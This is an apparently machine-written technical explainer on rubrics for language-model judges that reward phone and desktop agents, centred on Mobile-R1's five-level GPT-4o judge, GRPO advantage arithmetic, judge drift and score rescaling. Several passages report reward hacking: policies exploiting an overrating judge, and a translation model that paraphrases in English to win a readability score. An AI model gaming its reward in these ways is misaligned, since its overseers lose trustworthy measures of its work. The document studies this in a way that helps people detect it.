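# Rubric design for language-model judges of agent behaviour: dimensions, rating levels and score rescaling

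## How a language model grades an agent's run and how the grade becomes a reward

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and a picture of the screen, then taps, types and scrolls. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The agent attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

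For many tasks, the reward comes from a second model, called the judge, which reads a record of the attempt and scores it using written instructions, called the rubric. Whoever writes the rubric must decide how many rating levels the judge can use, whether it assesses the same aspects of quality in every task, and how its scores are converted into rewards. Each choice can change how much the scores vary and what the policy learns from them.

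Language models were used as judges before they were used to grade agents. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, traces the practice to the difficulty of evaluating open-ended work, which people grade well but only in small amounts, and which automatic metrics can grade at any scale but without capturing its meaning. Once the models' verdicts came close enough to human ones on many open-ended tasks, developers began to use them as rewards too. A wrong grade used as a reward changes the model being trained, rather than just misstating how good it is, as a wrong grade in a benchmark would.

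### One phone task from instruction to update

In *Mobile-R1*, Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) to operate Chinese phone apps. One task is to open the shopping app Taobao, search for an iPhone 16 Pro Max and put it in the cart. The apps run in an emulator, which simulates a phone on a computer. At each of up to 14 steps, the model receives recent screenshots and the text of its earlier steps, then writes out its reasoning, describes its next action and issues a command, such as a click at a given point.

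The saved sequence of instruction, screenshots and actions is the run, which many papers call a trajectory. The model makes four runs of the same task, with some randomness in its choices so that they differ, and these four form a rollout group. Suppose one run goes straight to the product and adds it to the cart. Two others get there after opening a wrong page. The remaining one finds the right phone and stops without adding it. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads each run and returns a short justification and a whole number from 0 to 4. Say the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 2. A script divides them by 4, which gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. (Gu and colleagues add a separate reward for correctly formatted output, which these numbers leave out.)

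The training algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It turns each reward into an advantage, a number for how strongly the update should make that run more or less likely:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here i numbers the runs in the group, r_i is the reward of run i, and A_i is its advantage. The mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. In the example, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The earlier division by 4 doesn't affect the advantages, because it divides both the numerator and the denominator by 4.

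GRPO then gives A_i to every token, or word fragment, that the model wrote during run i. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. The direct run therefore becomes more likely and the unfinished one less likely. The two middle runs have no effect because their rewards equal the mean. Since those rewards are the same, training also cannot use any difference in quality between the two runs. If the judge had given all four runs a 3, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

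Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of attempts. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this requires every attempt to begin from the same state, which is easy for a maths question but much harder for an agent in a live environment, where a shopping cart, for example, has to be emptied before the next run. Every step of a run also receives the same credit, so training reinforces an unnecessary tap in the best run along with the rest of its steps.

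Group size also affects how much one scoring error by the judge affects the other runs. Murphy gives eight as a common size, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and the phone agent made four runs per task. With four runs, an error in one score shifts the group's mean by a quarter of that error, which changes the advantages of the other three.

### Why a judge and not a program

In mathematics and coding, a program can often supply the reward by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests. This sometimes works for phone tasks too. A script could in principle read the contents of a shopping cart, for example, but someone has to write a different script for each task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports using a judge because its tasks were too diverse for anyone to check the resulting system state for each one. Other goals are too ambiguous for any fixed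 rule. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe rules as the most precise kind of reward and judges as the kind that covers the widest range of tasks, at some risk of hallucination.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built checking programs for 33 desktop applications and compared their accuracy with that of a language-model judge. People graded 120 finished runs. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 of them, and the judge, working from the same checklist, matched it on 95. Mistakes that matter can be hard to see in a screenshot, such as when an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

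The programs were less accurate at first, agreeing with people on about 85% of the tasks before a round of debugging, compared with 79% for the judge. The debugging itself relied on a language model's verdicts to find checkers that might be wrong. Wei and colleagues also set aside 17 tasks that no program could fully check. It is difficult, for example, for a program to check whether an arrow in a diagram connects the two intended boxes.

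The judge's weakness comes partly from the record it grades. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that such a judge works from a finished recording, often dozens of steps long, and cannot inspect anything the recording leaves out. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, uses a deterministic check instead of a judge wherever one exists. Otherwise, it mostly asks the judge narrow yes/no questions and uses code to weight and add up the answers.

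### What a rubric contains

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing their output. A dimension is a named aspect of quality, such as task completion. A criterion is usually narrower, a single requirement that a judge can check, such as "the cart contains an iPhone 16 Pro Max". An anchor is the text that describes a run at a given level. On the phone agent's scale, the anchor for 3 describes a task mostly done, with some imperfection or inefficiency.

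Levels like these are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no known spacing. The step from 3 to 4 might reflect one wasted tap, while the step from 1 to 2 might reflect whether the agent got lost or got halfway through the task. Dividing by 4 makes each step worth 0.25, so both count equally in the advantage formula.

A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric produces separate scores for each dimension, which someone must then combine. Chen and colleagues add atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes/no criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, a single judge call marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the normalised weighted total. The phone agent's rubric is a hybrid. It names two dimensions but requires only one number, so the judge weighs them internally and nobody can adjust the weighting. Finer division is not always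 better. Chen and colleagues cite work in which holistic judges with detailed rubrics beat atomic ones on tasks that require completeness, because omissions are harder to notice when judging each criterion separately.

A rubric may use the same dimensions for every task, or the designer (or another model) may write new ones for each, such as "correct product" for a shopping task and "correct date" for a calendar task.

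A score can cover the whole run, which Murphy calls an outcome reward, or a single step, which Murphy calls a process reward. *E-valuator* (2025) writes the run up to step t as H_t = (o_0, a_1, …, a_t, o_t), where o_0 is the instruction, each a is an action and each later o is what the agent observes after the preceding action. A step-level judge scores every H_t, while a run-level judge scores only the last. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires the judge to state, as well as a score, which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it.

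*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for step scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. Step scores can show where a run went wrong, which a single score for the whole run can't, but the judge has more chances to err because a 14-step run needs 14 scores instead of one.

### Variance, bias and drift

Suppose the correct score for a run is the 2 that a panel of careful people would agree on. A noisy judge scores the run five times and returns 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2. These scores have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.4. A lenient judge returns 3 all five times, so its variance is zero and its bias is +1. Averaging repeated calls brings the noisy judge's score closer to 2, but the lenient judge's average stays at 3.

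These faults affect training differently. If the lenient judge adds a point to every run in a group, the mean also rises by a point and the advantages stay the same, but this works only if no run is already at the top of the scale. With the same leniency, the four Taobao runs' scores change from 4, 3, 3, 2 to 4, 4, 4, 3, because the scale stops at 4. The direct run now ties with the two that took a wrong turn, and all three receive an advantage of +0.58. Subtracting the mean does not remove a bias toward some runs, such as those that end with a confident statement of success, or noise, which can change the order within the group. *RAR^2* (2026) estimated that in training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, criteria on which the judge's verdicts were unstable supplied more than 40% of the learning signal.

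Papers use "judge drift" to mean at least four things. The mildest is variance in the score from call to call when the model, the rubric and the run all stay the same.

Changing the wording of a judge's prompt can also change its scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) did this deliberately, keeping the same model and 0 to 4 scale but using a harsher prompt that tells the judge to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. The effect can be accidental too. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that safety judges' verdicts shift with minor changes to the rubric's wording, regardless of the behaviour under review.

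Replacing a judge model with a newer version can also change its grades by a large amount. The evidence comes from judges of text, so the size of the effect may differ for agent runs. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used Claude Opus and Gemini to review research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between an earlier and a later version, while repeating the review with the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the research proposals selected as the top 30%. The new version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and a judge that did this to a rollout group would produce almost nothing but ties. A fixed correction would not help, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on student essays and found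 that severity shifted in all five, but not in a consistent direction.

The remaining kind is drift only in a loose sense, because the judge may stay the same while the policy, and therefore its runs, change during training. *EvoRS* (2026) warns that accuracy on a fixed set of outputs does not ensure a useful reward later, and *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining its reward model as the policy changed. Training can also push the policy toward whatever the judge overrates. *Rubric Dropout* tracks this by grading the policy's output every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant amount, so a widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

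Gaps in a rubric can make grades misleading even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model scored higher than its starting version under the rubric, but equally strong judges preferred the starting version when they compared the two without a rubric.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers test how far they can trust a judge by comparing its scores with people's scores on the same runs, or with its own scores on a second pass. The usual statistics can give very different answers. For example, if people score four runs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the judge puts the runs in exactly the same order as people do, but each of its scores is one level too high.

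| Statistic | What it measures | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | The share of runs on which both scores are identical | 0% |
| Rank correlation | Whether both put the runs in the same order, from −1 to 1. Spearman's version correlates the ranks; Kendall's counts pairs of runs in the same order against pairs in the opposite order | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | Exact agreement beyond chance, given how often each rater uses each level; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect | −0.23 |
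| Cohen's kappa, quadratic-weighted | As above, but a disagreement costs the square of its distance, so two levels apart counts four times as much as one | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | One minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of raters, missing scores and a choice of distance | 0.71 with squared distance |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | The share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between runs, as opposed to raters or noise. One version ignores a constant offset between raters and another counts it | 1.00 or 0.77 |

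Plain kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of exact agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. In the example, p_o is 0 and p_e is 3/16, so kappa is negative. The quadratic weights assume evenly spaced levels, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

GRPO depends mainly on how the runs within a group compare, so rank correlation seems a natural statistic for a training judge, provided it is computed among runs of the same task. If runs from many tasks are pooled, the correlation can be high merely because the judge separates easy tasks, where most runs succeed, from hard ones. Telling apart four attempts at the same task is a stricter test, and *EvoRS* says that a useful reward must distinguish between responses to the same query.

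## A case report: the five-level judge in Mobile-R1

Mobile-R1, the phone agent in the Taobao example, comes from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. Gu and colleagues printed the judge's full prompt, compared some of its scores with human scores, and gave reasons for the number of levels, the fixed dimensions and the rescaling.

Mobile-R1 used the judge only in the last of three training stages. In the first, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, learned the output format by imitating examples that people had corrected. In the second, it practised single steps, and a program gave it a reward of 1 if a tap landed on the right part of the screen or the typed text matched the annotators' text, and 0 otherwise. A correct format earned a further point. In the third, the agent attempted whole tasks in live apps, where it could take routes that no annotator had marked, and GPT-4o scored the result.

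This stage used 100 tasks, 20 for each of five shopping, travel and video apps. It went through them twice, with four runs per task each time, so the judge had about 800 runs to score.

### The judge's prompt

For each run, GPT-4o receives the user's instruction, the agent's reasoning and action at every step, and screenshots taken at the start and after each action. The prompt is in Chinese, like the apps, and has two dimensions. Trajectory coherence covers whether the steps lead towards the goal, whether the actions are clear and specific, and whether any of them are redundant. Task completion covers whether the run did what the user wanted, carried out every necessary interaction and handled errors properly.

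The judge gives one score for both, using these anchors:

| Score | What the run looks like |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | The task is perfectly complete, and the steps are logical with no obvious redundancy |
| 3 | The task is mostly complete, but the result is imperfect because the instruction was difficult or unclear, or the route was inefficient |
| 2 | Some actions succeed, but limits of the task or the environment keep the agent from fully reaching the goal, or the run ends in a loop or an error |
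| 1 | The agent takes only a few actions and makes some attempt, but strays early or is very inefficient |
| 0 | Nothing useful happens: the agent gets stuck or loops from the start, or the task is inaccessible |

Most of the anchors mix the two dimensions. A 3 can go to a run that finishes the task by a roundabout route, or to a tidy run that leaves a small part undone. A user would probably care about the difference, but both runs earn the same reward. Other runs don't fit any anchor well. The anchor for 2 covers tasks left unfinished because of the task itself or the environment, but the Taobao run found the right phone and then stopped when neither prevented it from finishing.

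According to a note after the anchors, the judge should consider a higher score for an unfinished run if the task is relatively complex and the run contains valuable attempts. A run whose actions contributed nothing gets no extra credit. The prompt doesn't define "complex" or specify how much to add. All four runs in a rollout group share a task, so its complexity is the same for each, but the judge scores each run separately and may apply the note to one and not another. Raising an unfinished run from 2 to 3 also gives it the same score as a run that finished inefficiently.

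A script divides the judge's score by 4 and adds the format reward, which is averaged over the run's steps and ranges from −1 to 1. If a well-formed step gets 1 and a malformed one −1, one malformed step in ten lowers the total reward by 0.2, while dropping a level on the judge's scale lowers it by 0.25. Without the division, dropping a level would lower it by 1, five times as much as the malformed step. Dividing by 4 has no effect on the advantages when the judge's score is the only reward, but here it sets the score's weight relative to formatting.

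### Where the rubric came from

The two dimensions come from *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a system for producing training data for phone and web agents. Its judge prompt has almost the same anchors and the same note about valuable attempts, but its scale runs from 1 to 5, so each of Mobile-R1's anchors is one number lower. The OS-Genesis judge, also GPT-4o, received the text of every step but only the last three screenshots, while Mobile-R1's judge receives every screenshot.

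Sun and colleagues used the scores for a different purpose. They had GPT-4o attempt a large number of tasks, then trained smaller models to imitate the recorded runs. The score set how often each run came up in training:

P(g_i) = R_i / (R_1 + … + R_N)

Here g_i is run i, R_i is its score and N is the number of runs. A run scored 5 is sampled five times as often as a run scored 1, the lowest score. On a 0 to 4 scale, the worst runs would never have been sampled, so moving the scale down a point would have changed the training data, but it doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

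This also explains the note. Earlier systems threw away unfinished runs, but Sun and colleagues wanted to keep them because they often contain useful exploration of an app. Scoring a valuable attempt higher means the smaller model trains on it more often. In Mobile-R1, scoring such attempts higher can help separate a promising failure from a hopeless one when none of the four runs finishes. But when one run does finish, it narrows the score gap that the policy should be learning from, between that run and the others.

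Sun and colleagues tested graded scores against two alternatives: a filter that kept only completed runs, and no scoring at all. Graded scores did best on tasks that state only an overall goal. The filter helped slightly on those tasks but made the agent worse at following step-by-step instructions. The filter also removed every unfinished run from the training data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using five levels instead of two.

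They also asked people to score a sample of 100 mobile and web runs. The rank correlation between the human and GPT-4o scores was 0.81 for mobile runs and 0.80 for web runs. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its scores had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.73 on mobile runs and 0.79 on web runs, so much of the ranking did not depend on which model was judging.

### Three claims about the design

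Gu and colleagues say three choices "further stabilize the judge". They use five levels to reduce the variance of the scores, fix the dimensions to limit drift, and put the scores on a 0 to 1 scale before using them as rewards. They make this argument in one sentence of an appendix on the human check and report no experiment to support it.

Gu and colleagues make their claim about variance without naming a scale for comparison. Five levels could give steadier scores than a 100-point scale but less steady scores than a plain pass or fail. Testing this would require scoring the same runs several times on each scale. Gu and colleagues used one scale and report no repeated scoring, so we don't know how much their judge's scores vary or whether another scale would make them vary more.

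Gu and colleagues don't define drift either. A fixed prompt rules out one kind, in which the judge looks at different aspects of quality from one task to the next. It doesn't prevent changes to the model behind the judge, which they limited by using a specific version of GPT-4o, dated August. Since the judge returns only one number, it can also give completion more weight in one call and coherence more weight in the next. Gu and colleagues didn't try other dimensions or a prompt without named dimensions.

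Rescaling happens after the judge has answered, so it can't make the judge more consistent. It could at most make training more stable, but Gu and colleagues didn't train a version on raw scores to check.

### Thirty runs checked by people

To check the judge's accuracy, Gu and colleagues took 30 runs that GPT-4o had scored, stratified to include all five levels. Three annotators scored each run with the same rubric, without seeing GPT-4o's score. The majority's choice counted as the human score.

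GPT-4o matched it on 21 of the 30 runs and was one level off on the other nine, an average error of 0.30 levels. Spearman's correlation was 0.92, Kendall's was 0.86 and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.92.

The sample of 30 runs is too small to estimate agreement precisely. The rate of exact agreement was 21 out of 30, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 52% to 83%. All 30 runs were within one level, but the lower limit for that rate is about 89%, so errors of two levels or more could still occur in up to about one run in nine.

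Gu and colleagues don't report the direction of the nine errors, which could come from leniency, noise or both. They also don't report how often the three annotators agreed with one another, which would show how much agreement the rubric allows even among people. Because the annotators used the same rubric, including the note, the check can show only that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do, not that the rubric rewards the right runs.

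The paper's argument relies mainly on the correlations. Gu and colleagues reason that GRPO depends on the order of runs within a rollout group, with the group mean cancelling part of any scoring error, and that the high rank correlation confirms the order is right. But the 30 runs were spread over all five levels, not drawn from a single rollout group, so many of the comparisons were easy. An error of one level won't change the order of a perfect run and one that got stuck on the first screen, for example. Four attempts at the same task by the same model are likely to be much closer together, so an error of one level can create a tie or reverse the order.

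A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the judge and the annotators use each level equally often, and that the judge's errors are as common at one level as at another. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores is then

r = 1 − D / (2V)

where D is the average squared difference between the two scores and V is the variance of the scores among the runs being compared. Quadratic-weighted kappa has the same value under these assumptions. Nine errors of one level in 30 runs make D equal to 0.3. The table keeps D fixed and changes only the spread of the runs.

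| Runs compared | V | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six runs at each of the five levels | 2 | 0.93 |
| Groups like the Taobao one, scored 4, 3, 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Groups with two 4s and two 3s | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The correlation in the top row is close to the reported 0.92. The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but in the bottom row its errors are large compared with the differences between the runs. If the errors are independent and go up as often as down, the judge will score a true 3 above a true 2 about 77% of the time, tie them 21% of the time and reverse them 2% of the time. That is still a useful signal, but much weaker than a correlation of 0.92 suggests.

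*A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression* quotes Bland and Altman's warning that a correlation depends on the population as well as on the two variables, and can be small merely because the population is restricted. Kappa also depends on the sample. It is higher when raters use all the categories about equally often, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* points out, and stratifying a sample by level pushes the ratings towards that pattern.

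The gap also appears in real judge scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variance in both sets of scores lay between prompts, which inflated the overall correlation. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

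Those were single answers, mostly from different models or system prompts, rather than four attempts by one agent. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) comes closer because it tests judges on research agents' runs. The judges were less accurate at picking the one verified run from among several flawed ones than at comparing it with a single flawed run. Part of that drop occurs because each extra candidate is another chance for a flawed run to get the top score. How far the correlation falls for Mobile-R1's judge is unknown. Gu and colleagues could have measured this by asking the annotators to score complete rollout groups.

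### What the third stage changed

Gu and colleagues presented the work at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They tested the agent on 500 runs that people had annotated step by step. Task success is the share of runs in which every step is correct. Tail success is the share in which the agent completes the task, even if it makes mistakes on the way.

| Model | Correct steps | Task success | Tail success |
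| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.5% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| After stage 1 (format) | 75.7% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| After stage 2 (single steps, program as judge) | 77.7% | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| After stage 3 (whole tasks, GPT-4o as judge) | 78.6% | 30.6% | 37.4% |

The stage with the language-model judge added 1.2 points of task success, or six runs out of 500, and 1.4 points of tail success, or seven runs. The second stage, which took its rewards from a program, had added 5.0 and 6.2 points, though it also had far more data.

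A difference of six runs could easily be chance. If the two models had faced separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the 1.2 points would be about 5.7 points either way. Because they faced the same tasks, a sharper comparison is possible, but it requires knowing how many tasks each model got right that the other got wrong. Six gains and no losses would be fairly good evidence of improvement, while 16 gains and 10 losses would not. Gu and colleagues give only the totals, and a single result for each stage, so the variation between training runs is also unknown. An earlier version of the paper gave much higher task success after the second and third stages, 48.0% and 49.4%, but the gain from the third stage was about as small.

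Some other evidence suggests that the third stage helped. Tail success kept rising as the stage went on, and the final model did best on the 225 test runs from apps that were not in the training data. Success on 50 random tasks on real phones rose by 24 points, but that gain covers all three stages. The reward climbed between the fourth and fourteenth updates and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence, because the reward consists of the judge's scores and the format reward, and it would also climb if the policy were learning to produce runs that GPT-4o overrates. Gu and colleagues don't say when in training the 30 checked runs came from, so we can't tell from the human check whether this happened.

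Gu and colleagues also tried skipping the second stage, but the reward stayed flat and the model was no better than after the first stage. They attribute this to sparse rewards, meaning that the agent succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. A five-level scale should help by giving partial credit, but if a weak agent fails all four attempts in much the same way, the judge may well give them all the same low score, and then the advantages are zero however many levels the scale has.

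The third stage introduced practice in live apps, GPT-4o as judge, the five levels, the two dimensions and the division by 4 all at once. Gu and colleagues trained no version with a different rubric, so even a much larger gain over the second stage would not have shown which change was responsible.

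## Theory: what rescaling scores does to the reward

Gu and colleagues count the division by 4 among the choices that stabilise their judge. If the judge's score is the only reward, the division has no effect on GRPO's advantages. To see why, replace every reward r in a rollout group with ar + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes a · mean(r) + b and the standard deviation (sd) becomes a · sd(r), so

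(ar_i + b − a · mean(r) − b) / (a · sd(r)) = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r) = A_i

The subtraction removes b and the division removes a. Dividing scores by 4 means a = 1/4 and b = 0. Shifting a 1 to 5 scale to 0 to 4, as Mobile-R1 did with the OS-Genesis anchors, means a = 1 and b = −1. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) relies on the same fact to reduce its method to GRPO for a single reward.

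The proof covers only maps that keep the relative spacing of the levels. Squaring the Taobao scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 gives 16, 9, 9 and 4, which changes the advantage of the two middle runs from 0 to −0.12. Dividing by 4 keeps that spacing, so it can change training only if another part of the calculation depends on the size of the score.

### Adding a second reward

The most common such case is adding the judge's score to another reward. Suppose a judge scores four runs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a program adds a format reward of 1 for well-formed output and 0 otherwise. Only the run that scored 4 has badly formed output.

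| Judge's score | Format reward | Sum, score undivided | Advantage | Sum, score divided by 4 | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | +0.96 | 1.00 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | +0.96 | 1.75 | +1.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.58 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.35 | 1.00 | −0.82 |

Training on the undivided scores makes the perfect run more likely. After the division, the perfect run ties with the failed one, and training makes both less likely. The judge's ratings are the same in both cases, but the division reduces the value of one rating level from a full format reward to a quarter of that reward.

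The format reward in Mobile-R1's sum ranges from −1 to 1. A run with half its steps malformed could therefore get a format reward of 0, so the table could describe a Mobile-R1 group without changes. A designer who divides by 4 only to tidy up the range is also choosing between two weightings, neither of which is correct in itself.

The effect of this choice depends more on how much each reward varies within a group than on its nominal range. If all four runs are formatted equally well, the format reward adds the same constant to each, and the division again makes no difference. This may have been the usual case for Mobile-R1, because its policy had already learned the format in two earlier stages.

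Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the dependence on spread. For rewards that are uncorrelated with one another, and a very large group, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is

sd of that reward / sd of the total

A reward with five times the spread of another has five times the correlation with the advantage. In an experiment that trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. GRPO raised one Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one published example, the model paraphrases the source in easy English instead of translating it into Japanese, and receives a readability score of 0.99.

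### Other places where the scale matters

Some algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtract a mean reward but don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group. RLOO subtracts the mean of the other runs in the group, which makes its advantages G/(G − 1) times Dr. GRPO's, where G is the number of runs. For the Taobao group, Dr. GRPO's advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1 with undivided scores and +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25 with divided ones. RLOO's are a third larger in both cases. Adding a constant to every score still has no effect on the advantages.

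Adam, a widely used optimiser, cancels most of a uniform fourfold cut in the advantages, because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The cut still changes the balance with other terms in the training objective. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents trained over several turns, gives the usual objective as the expected advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, plus a bonus for varied output. If the advantages shrink to a quarter, the penalty and the bonus become four times as strong relative to them. Someone who divides the scores by 4 under Dr. GRPO or RLOO would therefore need to divide the coefficients of the penalty and the bonus by 4 to keep the same balance.

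GRPO code usually adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the invariance only approximate, because dividing the scores shrinks the standard deviation but not ε. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 0.0001. The smallest nonzero standard deviation that four whole-number scores can have is 0.433, or 0.108 after dividing by 4, and in both cases ε changes the advantages by less than 0.1%. The effect would matter only if ε were much larger or the scores were rescaled to a much narrower range.

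Thresholds have to be rescaled along with the scores, which is easy to forget. If a run receives its format reward only when the judge gives it at least 3, the threshold has to become 0.75 after the division. If it stays at 3, no run ever receives the reward. Conditions like this can be more useful than weights. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Under GRPO, halving the weight on shortness hardly changed how many answers ran too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2% and accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%.

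If rewards are multiplied together, dividing one of them by 4 divides every product by 4, and GRPO removes the factor as before. But shifting the scale can change how runs rank. Suppose that on a 0 to 4 scale, one run scores 3 with a format reward of 0.5 and another scores 1 with a format reward of 1. The products are 1.5 and 1, so the run with the higher score gets the higher reward. On a 1 to 5 scale, the same runs score 4 and 2, and both products are 2.

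### What a one-level error does

Gu and colleagues argue that the group mean cancels part of any scoring error. It does cancel an error that all the runs share, but dividing by the standard deviation amplifies an error in a single score.

Suppose four runs are equally good and deserve a 4, but the judge gives one of them a 3. The mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are +0.58 for three of the runs and −1.73 for the other. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, as Olaleye and colleagues do, which gives +0.5 and −1.5.) Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 produce exactly the same advantages, so GRPO penalises a run that lost one level by mistake as strongly as a run that failed completely. Dr. GRPO, on the undivided scores, would give the misjudged run −0.75 and the failed run −3.

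*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that the average squared advantage in a group is 1 whenever the rewards differ at all, and 0 when they are all the same. The update is therefore full-sized even when the rewards hardly differ. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the reward difference, not its size. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove the same for evolution strategies, a training method that compares randomly altered copies of a model.

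Larger groups help a little. When one score out of G differs from the rest, its advantage has magnitude √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four runs and 2.65 for eight. But the group's update weights each run by 1/G, so that run's contribution falls from 0.43 to 0.33.

Errors of this kind may be common. In the 30-run check, GPT-4o's score differed from the human score by one level in nine runs (30%). If it made independent errors at that rate on groups of four runs that all deserved a 3, it would score all four correctly in only 24% of groups (0.7 to the fourth power). In about three groups out of four, training would receive a full-sized update even though the runs deserved the same score. This estimate is pessimistic, since some of the nine errors may have come from a leniency shared across runs, which subtracting the group mean would remove, and the annotators may have been wrong in others.

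When the runs do differ, the judge usually gets the direction right. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's error as normally distributed noise and asks how often a run's advantage has the correct sign. If the noise has standard deviation σ, subtracting the group mean leaves noise of σ√(1 − 1/G). For a run whose true score is one standard deviation s from the group's mean, the chance of the correct sign is

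Φ( s / (σ√(1 − 1/G)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Taking σ² as 0.3, the average squared error in the 30-run check, and four runs per group, the chance is 93% for groups spread like the Taobao one (s = 0.71) and 85% for two 4s and two 3s (s = 0.5). It would drop to 66% if the true differences were as small as 0.2 of a level. So small errors do matter little while the runs are far apart. They matter much more as the policy improves and its attempts at a task become alike.

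Averaging several calls to the judge reduces the noise, but GRPO magnifies whatever is left. If a judge scores each of four equal runs five times and returns a single 3 among nineteen 4s, the averages are 4, 4, 4 and 3.8, and the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. Averaging helps only in groups where the runs really differ, because the remaining noise is then smaller relative to those differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a recommender trained on the averaged choices of several people, where an item named by one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with such rewards diverged, which the paper treats as a worst case. Another went well once its lists were kept to a controlled length.

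### How low reward variance amplifies noise

Wang and colleagues turn the one-level example into a general result. They write each observed reward as a run's true expected reward plus noise with variance σ², and call the variance of the observed rewards among runs of one task RV. From K runs, GRPO forms an estimate ĝ of the gradient g, the direction in which to change the model. Its expected squared error has a lower limit:

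E‖ĝ − g‖² ≥ (1/K) · (σ² / RV) · E‖s‖²

Here, s is the gradient of a run's log-probability, which doesn't involve the reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, the limit would contain σ² instead of σ² / RV. Dividing by a small RV raises the limit, so tasks whose runs score almost alike produce the noisiest updates. Dividing every score by 4 makes both σ² and RV sixteen times smaller, so the limit doesn't change.

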